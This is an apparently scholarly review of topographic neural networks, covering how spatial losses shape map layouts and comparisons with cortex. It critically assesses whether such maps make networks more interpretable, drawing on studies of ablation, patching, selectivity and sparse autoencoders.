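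Local spatial rules have this problem because they depend only on the distances between units. In the last layer of an All-TNN, where opposite edges count as neighbours, the loss is the same wherever a cluster forms, so the random starting weights determine its position. Giving the sheet real edges helps only a little, because a square map still has eight equivalent versions when rotated or mirrored.

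Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, fixed the layout by extending their earlier wiring penalty to the connections that bring visual input to the sheet. They first converted each image so that one axis is distance from the centre of gaze and the other is the angle around it. A convolutional network processes this image and passes the result to two topographic layers. Long connections from the convolutional network to the first topographic layer increase the loss. One side of the sheet is therefore close to input from the centre of gaze and the other to input from the periphery.

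The model learned to recognise 100 faces, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene. Scenes usually fill a person's view, so the researchers showed them at an average relative size of 0.8, and faces and objects at 0.4. In all eight networks, which differed only in their seed, face units gathered on the side near central input and scene units on the side near peripheral input, with object units in between. The same order appears in the brain scans of the eight people the researchers compared with the networks.

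They then trained eight more networks without the penalty on input connections, and strengthened the local penalty to compensate. These networks still had clear clusters, but the positions varied from one network to the next, so the average map was weak. The local penalty is therefore enough for clusters to form, and the input wiring determines where they form.

Blauch and colleagues tested whether the consistent layout only reflects image position, with "face units" responding to anything small and central. They identified the regions using medium-sized images and tested them at relative sizes from 0.2 to 1. The regions kept their preferences across almost the whole range. In networks trained with less variation in size, the scene region became less selective when scenes were small. Training on more varied sizes thus seems to turn a preference for part of the visual field into a preference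 for a category.

As expected, removing a strip of units that made up a quarter of the first topographic layer mainly harmed face recognition when the strip was on the central side and scene recognition when it was on the peripheral side.

Differences in viewing size don't explain the whole layout, because faces ended up closer to the central input than objects did, even though both had the same size distribution. Perhaps distinguishing 100 people depends more on fine detail at the centre of the image than distinguishing 100 kinds of object. Training with the sizes of faces and scenes swapped would show how much of the order comes from size and how much from the task.

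The experiment shows that input wiring can determine the layout, but other connections could do the same in the brain. Blauch and colleagues acknowledge that links to language areas, for example, affect which side of the brain responds to written words. They also weigh the evidence from people born blind against the finding that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop face regions. A suitable place on the cortex therefore doesn't seem to be enough without the relevant experience.

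### Bodies, hands and tools

A model can put faces and scenes in the right order and still miss other parts of the cortical map. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (Cortinovis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with categories that differ in how people use them. The researchers scanned 18 people as they looked at faces, headless bodies, hands, tools, other objects that can be picked up, such as a glass, and large objects that can't, such as a bed. The researchers matched the three kinds of object for shape and orientation.

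On the outer side of the left hemisphere, the preferred category changed from bodies to hands, then tools, then other graspable objects. Neighbouring regions overlapped, and the overlap between the hand and tool regions covered 45% of the smaller one, even though hands are animate and tools are not. Large objects produced no significant region there. On the underside of the brain, animate and inanimate categories didn't overlap, and large objects produced a stronger response than tools. The right hemisphere had no comparable action-based layout.

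Cortinovis and colleagues then showed the same pictures to TDANNs trained from five seeds. They divided the last layer's sheet into 1-millimetre squares and measured how well the share of units selective for one category predicted the share selective for another. A score of 1 means the two always occur together, 0.5 means no relation, and 0 means one excludes the other. Scores averaged 0.68 within the animate categories and 0.74 within the inanimate ones.

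The networks showed no sign of the action layout. Hands overlapped with tools (0.59) no more than with other graspable objects (0.594). The 50 units most selective for tools responded about as strongly to the other two kinds of object, so the networks hardly had a tool region. Other units clearly preferred faces, bodies or hands.

The researchers describe separate clusters for animate and inanimate things, but even this successful part of the comparison has a weakness. The average score between the two groups was 0.51, which means they were unrelated at the scale of a square. Strict separation would give a score well below 0.5. The clearest evidence for the division is that individual units rarely responded to both categories.

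The networks probably lack the action layout more because of what they learned than because of how they arranged it. The researchers compared the networks' activity with people's ratings of how much each thing is used to act on other objects. They found no significant match in any layer, including those of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained to recognise actions in videos. A spatial rule can't map a property that the network doesn't represent. This result is also a problem for the view that the map is latent in a trained network, at least for networks trained on these tasks.

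Cortinovis and colleagues offer two possible origins for the brain's layout. It may form because hands and tools often appear together, which would activate their neurons at the same time, or it may come from using tools. They suggest training agents that have to grasp and use objects. An easier first test would be to train a topographic network on video from head-mounted cameras, which constantly shows hands and tools together. If the action layout still didn't form, the tool-use explanation would become more plausible.

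### Using a map to choose where to stimulate

These comparisons all use responses to images. Mehrer and colleagues tested whether a topographic network could predict the effects of changing brain activity directly. They worked with two macaques with electrode grids in the inferotemporal cortex.

The researchers first found the part of the network's sheet that best matched the tissue under the electrodes. They recorded the monkeys' responses to 4,000 computer-generated images, showed the same images to TDANNs, and moved a simulated grid of 64 electrodes over the sheet. They kept the position and angle at which the simulated and real electrodes responded most alike.

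For each site, the researchers generated a sequence of seven images that gradually changed towards the site's preference. A monkey briefly saw one image from the sequence, then chose which of the two end images looked more like it. On half the trials, an electrode delivered a 50-microampere current for 200 milliseconds. The researchers measured how far the current shifted the monkey's choices towards one end of the sequence.

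To predict the shift, the researchers raised the activity of units around the matching point on the sheet, with smaller increases farther away, and had the network perform the same task. They then tested the combinations of site and image sequence for which the network predicted the largest shifts.

In the first experiment, larger predicted shifts went with larger real ones, with a correlation of 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. The reported p-values imply about 15 combinations of site and sequence in the first monkey and 19 in the second. However, the average shift wasn't significantly different from zero, so the network predicted which combinations would work better than others but didn't reliably find ones that worked.

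The second experiment allowed electrodes to be closer together, which gave more sites to choose from. It involved only one monkey because the other's recordings had deteriorated. This time the monkey's choices shifted in the intended direction (p = 0.043). The average shift was moderate, at 0.67 times the standard deviation across the tested combinations. But the correlation with the network's predictions fell to 0.09. Judging from the statistics, only about a dozen combinations were tested, too few to rule out a correlation as high as in the first experiment. Neither experiment produced both results the researchers hoped for, accurate predictions and a reliable shift.

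The experiment is still interesting because, unlike a comparison of recorded responses, it depends on the layout. An ordinary network with no sheet can contain units that respond to images much as a neuron does. But a current also activates the neurons around the electrode. To predict its effect, a model needs the right preferences at the site and in the surrounding tissue, and it must also capture how that activity affects the choice. A sheet with a matching unit at every electrode but the wrong units in between would pass a test based on recorded responses but could fail this one.

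Mehrer and colleagues haven't yet shown that the layout made the difference. They acknowledge that they didn't stimulate randomly chosen sites for comparison. The image sequences also came from the monkeys' own recordings, so the intended direction of the shift was based on brain data, not the network's map. One useful control, which would need no further work with animals, would be to keep the unit at each matched electrode, shuffle the units around it, and recalculate the predictions. If the shuffled sheet predicted the monkeys' choices equally well, the map would have contributed nothing to the correlation.

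## Arguments for and against reading a network from its map

Whether a map helps people understand a network is a separate question from how closely it resembles the cortex. Supporters of using maps for interpretation argue mostly from neuroscience, where researchers find a region, record from it, and then stimulate or damage it. Critics doubt that regions are the right parts to study in a network.

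### What a map could offer

The simplest benefit of a map is that it leaves less to inspect. A layer may have thousands of units in arbitrary order, so a researcher may have to study them one by one. On a smooth map, neighbouring units behave alike, so the researcher can study a few dozen regions instead. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025), a study of topographic language models, describes spatial organisation as one way in which the brain is easier to interpret than a deep network.

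Regions are also natural targets for interventions. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce harmful behaviour by intervening on clusters linked to unwanted outputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that a spatial loss makes clusters compact enough to stimulate or suppress as a whole, whereas ordinary networks lack such local targets. Driving Topo-Omni's face region made the model report faces almost everywhere, but driving the body, scene and object regions towards their own categories had much weaker effects. Suppressing those three regions left face recognition almost intact, so disturbing selective units does not by itself impair it.

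Maps might also make networks with different random seeds easier to compare. Unit 52 in one network has no counterpart in another, but a researcher could check whether both have a face region, how large each region is and what borders it. Comparing the regions' positions works only if something fixes where they form, such as the input wiring in Blauch and colleagues' model.

### Whether these uses need a map

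Neuroscientists target regions partly because their tools require it. In software, a researcher can switch off any set of units, adjacent or not, so similar experiments are possible without a map, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their target units by selectivity within a region, and moving those units to random positions after training, with their connections intact, would not have changed the results.

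Targeting a whole patch of the map could be less precise than targeting individual units. Suppose a developer wants to stop a driverless car's vision network from identifying individual people. On a smooth map, the units that identify people may lie next to units that detect whether anyone is on the road, so disabling the whole patch could also make the car worse at detecting pedestrians. Choosing units by what they do would avoid some of that damage.

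Researchers can also find groups of units without a map. *ADAG* (2026) describes a method that sorts the units behind a language model's answer into clusters and labels each cluster automatically. In one example, switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the model's probability for "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised its probability for "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

The same is true of comparisons between networks. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) compared networks from different seeds by looking for combinations of units that vary together in both. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", which are matching pairs of units in two models, one of which generates images.

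AlKhamissi and colleagues also used Topo-Omni to look for undiscovered regions in the human brain. They grouped short video segments by content, kept the groups that the model's units distinguished well, and compared 83 people's brain scans during those segments with their scans during the rest. This revealed areas, mostly in the prefrontal cortex, that responded more to animals or to natural landscapes. However, each group's score was the median *t* statistic over all units, which would not change if the units were rearranged at random. The researchers say a version of the model without a map could also be used. All the animal segments came from one video and all the landscape segments from another, so the brain areas may be responding to something else about those videos.

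The advantage of a map is therefore mainly that people can take in a picture much faster than a list of 4,000 units. But Krug and colleagues made such pictures by arranging the units of networks that were already trained, so this advantage alone isn't a reason to train with a spatial loss.

### Features spread over many units

A more basic objection is that units may be the wrong things to put on a map. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examine in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a network represents a concept as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units. If *h*(*i*) is the activity of unit *i* and *d*(*i*) is its weight in the combination, the strength of the feature is

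s = Σ d(i) · h(i).

The order of the terms makes no difference to a sum, so moving the units leaves every feature as it was.

Suppose three units respond to a face with activities of 2, 2 and 0, to a dog with 0, 2 and 2, and to a car with 2, 0 and 2. Adding the first two activities, subtracting the third and halving the result gives 2 for the face and 0 for the dog and the car. The layer therefore represents faces, but because each unit responds to two of the three things, no arrangement of the units would produce a region for faces alone.

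A supporter can reply that a spatial loss may change the features themselves because it acts during training. That is possible, but Ranka and colleagues found that the loss didn't make individual units more selective.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automated measure of interpretability and found directions that scored higher than individual units. However, earlier work found that units match human concepts better than random directions do. A map of units therefore shows something meaningful, but probably not the network's clearest features.

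Lesions are also harder to interpret when a feature is spread across many units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a language model with a unit that separated function words, such as "the", from content words. Switching off that unit's output hardly changed the model's predictions, but removing the feature's whole direction from the layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. Damaging one patch of a map could similarly leave most of a feature intact.

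Directions are hard to interpret too. Chiaburu and colleagues tested the features that sparse autoencoders find in vision models. They gave a language model captions of image patches and had it guess what a feature detects. A language model then used that guess to predict the feature's activity on other images, and the feature was scored on how accurate the prediction was. This score did not correlate with the standard measures of interpretability, and those measures did not correlate with one another. A claim that maps make networks "more interpretable" should therefore not rest on a single measure.

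### What a region's label covers

Researchers name regions after the images that activate them most, but which images count as "most" depends on a cut-off. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this makes labels unstable. If *f* is the distribution of a feature's activity over images and *m* is the cut-off, the share of selected images that lie within a small distance δ above the cut-off is about

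δ · f(m) / ∫ f(u) du,

where the integral runs from *m* upwards. This share can be large when the selected images are rare. If activity followed a bell curve, for example, raising the cut-off from 3 to 3.1 standard deviations above the mean would remove 28% of the selected images. The feature might then seem to mean something different. Their numerical test of this instability used a simple two-dimensional model instead of real photographs, so it doesn't show how often labels change in practice.

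A contrast between two sets of stimuli can also pick out the wrong property. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language and vision-language models. To find units for reasoning about other people's thoughts, they compared responses to ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared responses to hard and easy sums. They then set the top 1% of units to zero.

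The "mathematics" units mattered more for understanding other people's thoughts than the units meant for that purpose. Removing the top units for a skill did not hurt performance on tests of that skill significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. Jamaa and colleagues recommend using larger and more varied stimulus sets.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a similar contrast between beliefs and photographs to find a region on Topo-Omni's sheet. That region's label needs its own lesion test, because the successful face experiments don't show that it is correct. But Jamaa and colleagues' results don't discredit all such contrasts. The team notes that an earlier study found language units this way, and that removing those units clearly impaired performance on language tasks.

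### Whether selective units matter

Researchers were already arguing about selective units before topographic networks became popular. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class with

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's mean response to its favourite class and μ₂ its mean response to all the others. They then set units to zero one at a time. In a network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on small colour photographs, the more selective units tended to matter less (−0.428). Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

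Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most.

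The two findings are compatible, because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers average accuracy by only 0.06 points. The worst of 365 classes will always show some drop by chance, but chance can't easily explain drops of 50 points, or why the affected classes matched what the units seemed to detect.

Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of units. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, while removing random units made almost no difference. But they chose the five units by how much damage their removal caused, so the result is weaker evidence for selectivity than it seems.

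Leavitt and Morcos then pointed out two limits of removing single units. Other units may do the same job, which hides the effect of the removal. A trained network may also depend on selective units even though it could have learned without them. They therefore added a term that rewards or penalises selectivity to the training objective, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

Penalising the class selectivity of single neurons raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by more than 2% on a reduced version of ImageNet. In a network trained on small photographs, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had moved to combinations of neurons, and found that it had mostly disappeared from those too. *Towards falsifiable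 interpretability research* (2020) suggests that the class selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks.

Later work found that the importance of class-selective units depends on the layer and the stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50s as they trained on ImageNet in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. Class selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then soon fell in the early and middle layers. Penalising it from the start harmed learning, but penalising it from the fifth epoch made little difference. Removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle layers, but in the last group of layers it did more damage throughout training.

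This makes it more likely that a face cluster in a late layer matters, at least in a ResNet. Vision transformers may be different. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in the deeper half of one transformer, removing the activity patterns associated with a class hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself.

These studies provide only indirect evidence about maps. Most measured selectivity for a single class, such as one breed of dog, whereas a face region responds to a much broader category. Many also removed units one at a time, which doesn't test the effect of losing a whole cluster. Studies that removed groups of units give more support to the idea that selective units matter. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing selective units one at a time seemed to do little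 harm, but removing them together seemed to do more. When Prince and colleagues removed all of a network's face units, the damage was also severe and specific.

### Smooth maps and redundant units

A map may look orderly because the network distinguishes fewer things, as happened with the activity-based self-organising maps. A large face region might likewise consist of 40 near-copies of one detector.

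Redundancy can make a network easier to understand. If 40 units do the same thing, a reader needs to understand only one of them. If the network still recognises images as well as an ordinary network, the map has made it easier to study without making it less capable. But if the network has lost some distinctions, it is simpler partly because it does less. Comparing networks with and without maps at equal accuracy would help to separate these cases.

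Copies of a detector can also make a map useful for lesion experiments. In an ordinary network, the copies may be anywhere in the layer, so removing a few has little effect. If a spatial loss gathers them into one patch, a single lesion can remove them all. This is probably the best argument that a cluster is more than a convenient picture, but it holds only if there are no copies outside the patch.

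### What the Topoformer maps showed

Binhuraib and colleagues found that a smooth map can still be hard to read. They trained a 16-layer topographic version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and tested it on eight sets of 76 sentences, each with two kinds of sentence to compare. The last layer had clear maps for animate versus inanimate subject matter, concrete versus abstract meaning, and visual versus motor content. Maps for grammatical differences were weak.

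The colours on these maps show how statistically reliable each unit's preference is, not how large it is. Sentences about animate and inanimate things produced very similar average activity across the whole sheet, and the preferences were small deviations from it. A map with a separate area for each kind therefore doesn't mean that each kind activates a different part of the sheet. Activity for the two kinds overlaps in the same way in ordinary language models.

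The researchers say the pictures made selectivity easier to see, but that the dimensions that organised the maps "were not easily interpreted". They say the same of the language areas in the human brain. The model's activity partly matched brain scans of five people reading sentences, but this match didn't depend on having a map.

Vision may be an easier case, because faces and places are more obvious categories than any in these language maps. Binhuraib and colleagues also averaged the activity over all the words in a sentence, which may have hidden clearer patterns. They suggest combining topography with methods for extracting monosemantic features, which would address the objection that units are the wrong things to map.

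### A face cluster in a late layer

Suppose a researcher trains a network with a spatial loss and finds 50 neighbouring units in a late layer that respond more to faces than to cars, chairs and houses. This shows that the units respond more strongly to these face photographs than to these other photographs, and that they lie together, which is unsurprising given the spatial loss. Stronger claims need further tests.

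| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The units respond to faces in general | Show new faces and new comparison images, such as clocks, hands and empty portrait backgrounds | The preference disappears, or the clocks work as well as faces |
| The network needs the cluster to recognise faces | Switch the cluster off and measure accuracy for faces and other categories | Face recognition survives, or everything gets equally worse |
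| The cluster's activity can make the network answer "face" | Copy its activity from a face image into the run on a car image | The answer stays "car", or copying random units works as well |
| It matters that the units are neighbours | Repeat the lesion and the patching with equally selective units that aren't adjacent | The scattered units have the same effect |

The size of a lesion's effect depends partly on how researchers disable the units. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activity did more damage than setting it to zero. A small effect doesn't mean that the cluster is irrelevant. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that features selective for particular names in a language model each contributed to predicting that name, but removing 15 of them at once still left 98% of the answers correct. Similarly, removing a face cluster that contributes to recognizing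 faces could have little effect if other units can take over.

Patching is a fairer test of whether the cluster is sufficient than increasing its activity, the method AlKhamissi and colleagues used. A large enough increase may produce activity that no real image would cause. Patching uses activity from a real face, though combining it with the rest of the network's response to the car can still be unnatural.

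The comparison with scattered units matters most for judging the map's value. The two sets should have the same number of units, equal selectivity, and similar levels of activity and sizes of weights. Weight size matters because Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger weights did more damage in their place-recognition network. Suppose removing the cluster lowers face accuracy from 80% to 50%. If removing the scattered set lowers it to 51%, selectivity explains the damage, and the map was useful only for finding the units. If removing the scattered set lowers it only to 70%, the cluster has a special role, perhaps because it contains all the copies of an important detector.

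A strong spatial loss may leave too few selective units outside the cluster for this comparison. The researcher could then use equally selective units from networks trained without the loss, though those networks may differ in other ways.

Even a cluster that passes all four tests may not be the network's whole system for faces. To support the claim that it is, a researcher would have to disable the face-selective units elsewhere and show that the network still recognises faces. Calling the cluster an understandable part of the network requires further evidence, because knowing that 50 units are needed for faces doesn't explain how they distinguish a face from a clock. The researcher would have to identify the features inside the cluster and correctly predict how changing each one alters the network's answers.

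## Experiments on whether topographic training aids interpretation

Deb and colleagues conclude that topography can improve interpretability, but their experiments measure accuracy, efficiency and resemblance to the brain. Few researchers have trained networks with and without a spatial rule and then examined both using mechanistic interpretability. Ranka and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, in vision transformers.

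### Nine vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. In each layer, the tokens exchange information through a step called attention. Ranka and colleagues trained a small standard transformer, ViT-S, on 126,688 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They placed the 384 units at the output of each attention step on a 16-by-24 sheet and added the loss

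L(topo) = α Σ ‖w(i) − w(j)‖²,

where w(i) holds the weights of unit *i* and the sum runs over pairs of adjacent units. They used three strengths (α = 0, 0.1 and 1) and three seeds for each, which makes nine networks.

They call this loss TopoLoss and credit it to Khosla, Murty, Tuckute and Kanwisher, but the paper they cite is by Deb and colleagues. The TopoLoss in that paper compares each sheet with a blurred copy and ignores the size of the weights. The squared differences used here fall to a quarter if all the weights halve, so a network could lower the loss just by shrinking its weights. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the typical weight was 27% larger with α = 1 than without the loss. Still, the results apply to a loss that is closer to Truong and Hasson's weight rule than to the original TopoLoss.

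Ranka and colleagues tested three hypotheses: that the loss makes single units more selective, that a sparse autoencoder then needs fewer active features, and that the units most active for a class gain more influence over the output. They took the main measurements in the middle of the network.

| Average of three networks | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
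| Selectivity of single units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Active autoencoder features per token | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
| Principal components needed for 95% of the variance | 167 | 158 | 142 |
| Effect of patching the 16 most active units, relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average distance between those 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |

### Single units stayed as mixed as before

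The selectivity score is

M = (ln 100 − H) / ln 100,

where *H* is the entropy of a unit's activity across the 100 classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, one that responds equally to ten classes scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all of them scores 0. The average of 0.234 is what a unit would score if it were equally active for 34 classes and inactive for the rest. With the strong loss, the equivalent number of classes is still 34. The share of units scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but in a layer of 384 units that is a change from one unit to three.

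So the spatial loss did not make units more selective for ImageNet classes, but they could still have become more monosemantic. A unit that detected only fur would respond to one understandable concept, yet it would score low on class selectivity because many classes of animal have fur. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that classes may be too coarse to capture textures and parts of objects.

### An autoencoder with too many active features

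The number of active autoencoder features fell by 11% with the strong loss. Ranka and colleagues take this as a sign of less superposition, meaning that fewer concepts have to share units. This conclusion has several problems.

The most basic problem is that the reported counts of active features don't match the described method. The autoencoder is said to have 2,048 features and keep only the 32 most active for each token, so the count could never exceed 32, yet the reported counts are between 1,134 and 1,306. A follow-up analysis used a different type of autoencoder, with 1,536 features and a penalty on activity, and found similar counts of 1,189 to 1,316. Perhaps the main results came from that type too.

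If so, the autoencoders were hardly sparse. In the follow-up, about 85% of the features were active for a typical token without the spatial loss. The autoencoders therefore described the activity of 384 units with more than 1,300 active features, which doesn't simplify it. The features were also less selective than the original units. Their average selectivity score was 0.021, which is what a feature would score if it responded equally to 91 of the 100 classes. The average rose to only 0.026 with the strong loss, and no feature scored above 0.3 in any network. Ranka and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that the loss doesn't affect selectivity. It could equally mean that the autoencoders failed to find clear features in any of the networks, in which case the results can't show whether the loss made a difference.

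The strong loss also raised the share of dead features, those active for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, from 0.2% to 3.8%. Ranka and colleagues describe this 19-fold rise as a sign of more specialised representations. But the autoencoder may simply have failed to use these features.

**Accuracy.** The networks with the strong loss were 1.6 percentage points less accurate, and a network that distinguishes fewer things may need fewer features. Across the nine networks, accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active features. Ranka and colleagues note that two of the three networks with the strong loss had fewer active features than their accuracy predicted. This is weak evidence, since at least two of three networks would fall below their predicted counts half the time by chance.

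They also argue that the feature count measures more than dimensionality, because with the weak loss the networks' activity needed fewer principal components even though the number of active features rose slightly. However, that rise was not statistically significant, and with the strong loss both measures fell, the number of components by 15%. Simpler activity could explain most or all of the drop in active features. Testing this would require networks of equal accuracy and autoencoders that reconstruct the activity equally well, because an autoencoder can always use fewer features by reconstructing the activity less faithfully.

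### Do clusters carry the cause?

Ranka and colleagues used patching to test how much a class's most active units affect the output. For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 most active units, copied those units' activity from an image of the class into the run on an image from another class, and measured how far the output score moved. They then did the same with 16 random units. The most active units moved the score 1.68 times as far as the random units without the spatial loss, and 2.79 times as far with the strong spatial loss.

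They conclude that "topographic clusters" are causally sufficient for a prediction and that training concentrates "causal mass" in spatially local structures. The experiment doesn't support this well, because they chose the 16 units by activity rather than position.

They checked afterwards whether the units were close together. The average distance between them was 9.95 grid steps with the strong loss, 10.60 in the networks without the loss, and 10.62 for a random set. The difference from the networks without the loss was statistically significant, but a compact patch of 4 by 4 units would have an average distance of only 2.1. The strong loss therefore gave an average distance only about 8% of the way from the random value to that of a compact patch.

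An average distance can hide small clusters, so the units may be more clustered than they appear. Four separate patches of four units, placed at random, would have an average distance of about 8.7. For eight pairs of neighbours scattered over the sheet, the average would be about 10.0, almost exactly the distance observed. The result is therefore compatible with many small groups, but not with the single cluster that a researcher would hope to find on a map.

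The networks with the weak loss are even harder to reconcile with the idea that clusters explain the effect. With a patching ratio of 2.27, they showed more than half of the total increase in influence, but the average distance between the units was 10.53, not significantly different from that in the ordinary networks.

On the other hand, these networks were as accurate as the ordinary ones, so lower accuracy can't explain their higher ratio. The spatial loss probably changed how the networks distribute influence over their units. It may have made the activity of a few units more extreme. If the activity of the 16 most active units differs more between two images, copying it changes the network more, wherever those units lie. Comparing them with random units doesn't control for this. A better control would be 16 units whose activity changes by the same amount but which are not especially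 active for the class.

The ratio would also rise if the loss reduced its denominator, the effect of patching random units, without giving the most active units more influence. In a one-class version of the test, patching the most active units in the three networks with the strong loss shifted the score by 0.89 to 1.28, and patching random units shifted it by 0.34 to 0.40. The same figures for ordinary networks would show which part of the ratio changed.

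"Sufficient" is also a strong word for these shifts. Raising a class's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any other class by about 2.7 if the other class's score stays the same, which may not be enough to change the network's answer. Ranka and colleagues also averaged the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so a shift away from the copied class counts as much as one towards it.

Treating the 60 combinations of class and network as independent overstates the evidence, but the test on one average per network (p = 0.082) may understate it. That p-value seems to come from the one-class version, whose ratios varied widely between seeds (3.77, 2.36 and 2.22). With 20 classes, the ratios were 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, and the same test would give a p-value of about 0.01 if all three ordinary networks had ratios close to their average of 1.68. The effect on these measurements is probably real,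 but three seeds are too few to tell much about its size.

The effect may also depend on the network. Ranka and colleagues repeated the experiment with a four-layer transformer, using one seed for each strength. The ratio was 1.19 without the loss, 1.42 with α = 0.1 and 1.12 with α = 1. They calculated that α = 0.38 in this network should exert the same pressure as α = 1 in the larger one, but the ratio at that strength was only 1.11. They suggest that the effect may need a deeper network, but the two networks also differ in width, accuracy and length of training, which could also explain the result.

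Ranka and colleagues could test the cluster interpretation more directly with their existing data, which include the patching ratio and the distance between the units for each of the 60 combinations. If clusters carry the causal effect, the ratio should be higher where the units lie closer together. They could also compare the 4-by-4 patch that responds most to a class with 16 equally active units from elsewhere on the sheet.

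### Short connections and visible modules

Penalising long connections is another way to make a network's parts visible. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) does this with a method called brain-inspired modular training. The penalty for each connection is its length times the absolute value of its weight. Every 200 steps or so, the algorithm also swaps units within a layer if this shortens the connections. The method favours networks with few connections, most of them short, but unlike the loss in the vision transformers, it doesn't reward similarity between neighbouring units.

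The results are easy to see in small networks. When two outputs depended on different inputs, the network split into two separate parts. Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three parts, each representing the numbers in a ring or a similar shape. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the parts vote on the answer. The visible layout led to a hypothesis about the mechanism, and removing the parts tested it.

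These were mostly tasks with a known mathematical structure, and the researchers judged the networks' interpretability largely by eye. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the method also helps an automatic search for circuits, the small sets of units behind a particular behaviour. The networks were fully connected and classified handwritten digits. To find the units that detect circles, the search copied the network's activity on a digit with a closed loop, such as 8, into its run on a similar digit without one, such as 3. It kept the units in each layer that brought the output closest to the output for the looped digit.

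The comparison separates the effects of the method's parts. An L1 penalty makes the network sparse by penalizing every connection, whatever its length. "Local" adds a penalty for length, and "swap" adds the rearranging of units. The table gives the difference between the circuit's outputs and the whole network's, so lower is better.

| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 |
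| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| L1 and swap | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| L1 and local | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| L1, local and swap | 1.27 | 1.33 |

Nainani concludes that modular training produces better circuits and makes them faster to find, but most of the improvement comes from sparsity. The L1 penalty, which does not depend on position, accounts for 86% of the total improvement for circles and 99% for straight lines. The search was less than 3% faster with the full method than with no penalty.

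The row for L1 and swap shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. Swapping units doesn't change what the network computes, so this network should do as well as the one with L1 alone, apart from side effects of the software. Yet the two differ by 0.39 for circles and 0.31 for lines. Compared with these differences, the full method's advantage over L1 is convincing for circles (1.07) but not for lines (0.05). The paper tested only one network of each type, so its confidence intervals reflect the choice of images, not variation between training runs.

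Nainani also warns that forcing a network to use fewer units might make each unit more polysemantic. A small circuit could then be harder to understand than a larger one.

### Tests in convolutional networks

Ranka and colleagues leave convolutional networks for future work. Krug and Stober (2019) had already trained one with a spatial rule to help interpret it, although it processed speech instead of images. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, they arranged each layer's channels on a grid and trained neighbours to have similar weights, hoping to find a region for each phoneme, or speech sound.

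For each phoneme, they located the 3-by-3 group of channels that responded most strongly. They then generated an input to activate this group as strongly as possible, a common way to find out what a unit detects. These inputs showed no patterns typical of their phonemes. Many regions responded strongly to the "T" sound, for instance, so the most active one probably held only part of the representation. The map was also hard to read until they smoothed it.

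This short study shows three phonemes and does not compare the network with one trained without the rule. But it is a fairly direct test of whether a region of a topographic map can serve as an understandable part of a network, and in this case it could not. Krug and Stober suggest that the rule should also discourage similar channels from lying far apart. This would address the problem of one sound having several regions, but not the possibility that each channel mixes several sounds.

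They and their colleagues later arranged the units of ordinary networks after training instead. Besides the mislabelled T-shirts, Krug and colleagues tested a digit network trained with 90% of its zeros labelled "one". The activity pictures for correctly and wrongly classified zeros were almost the same, which was a sign of the false labels. But they saw a similar pattern for sneakers and ankle boots in another network, which had confused the two classes without any false labels. The pattern can therefore come from either false labels or ordinary confusion between classes.

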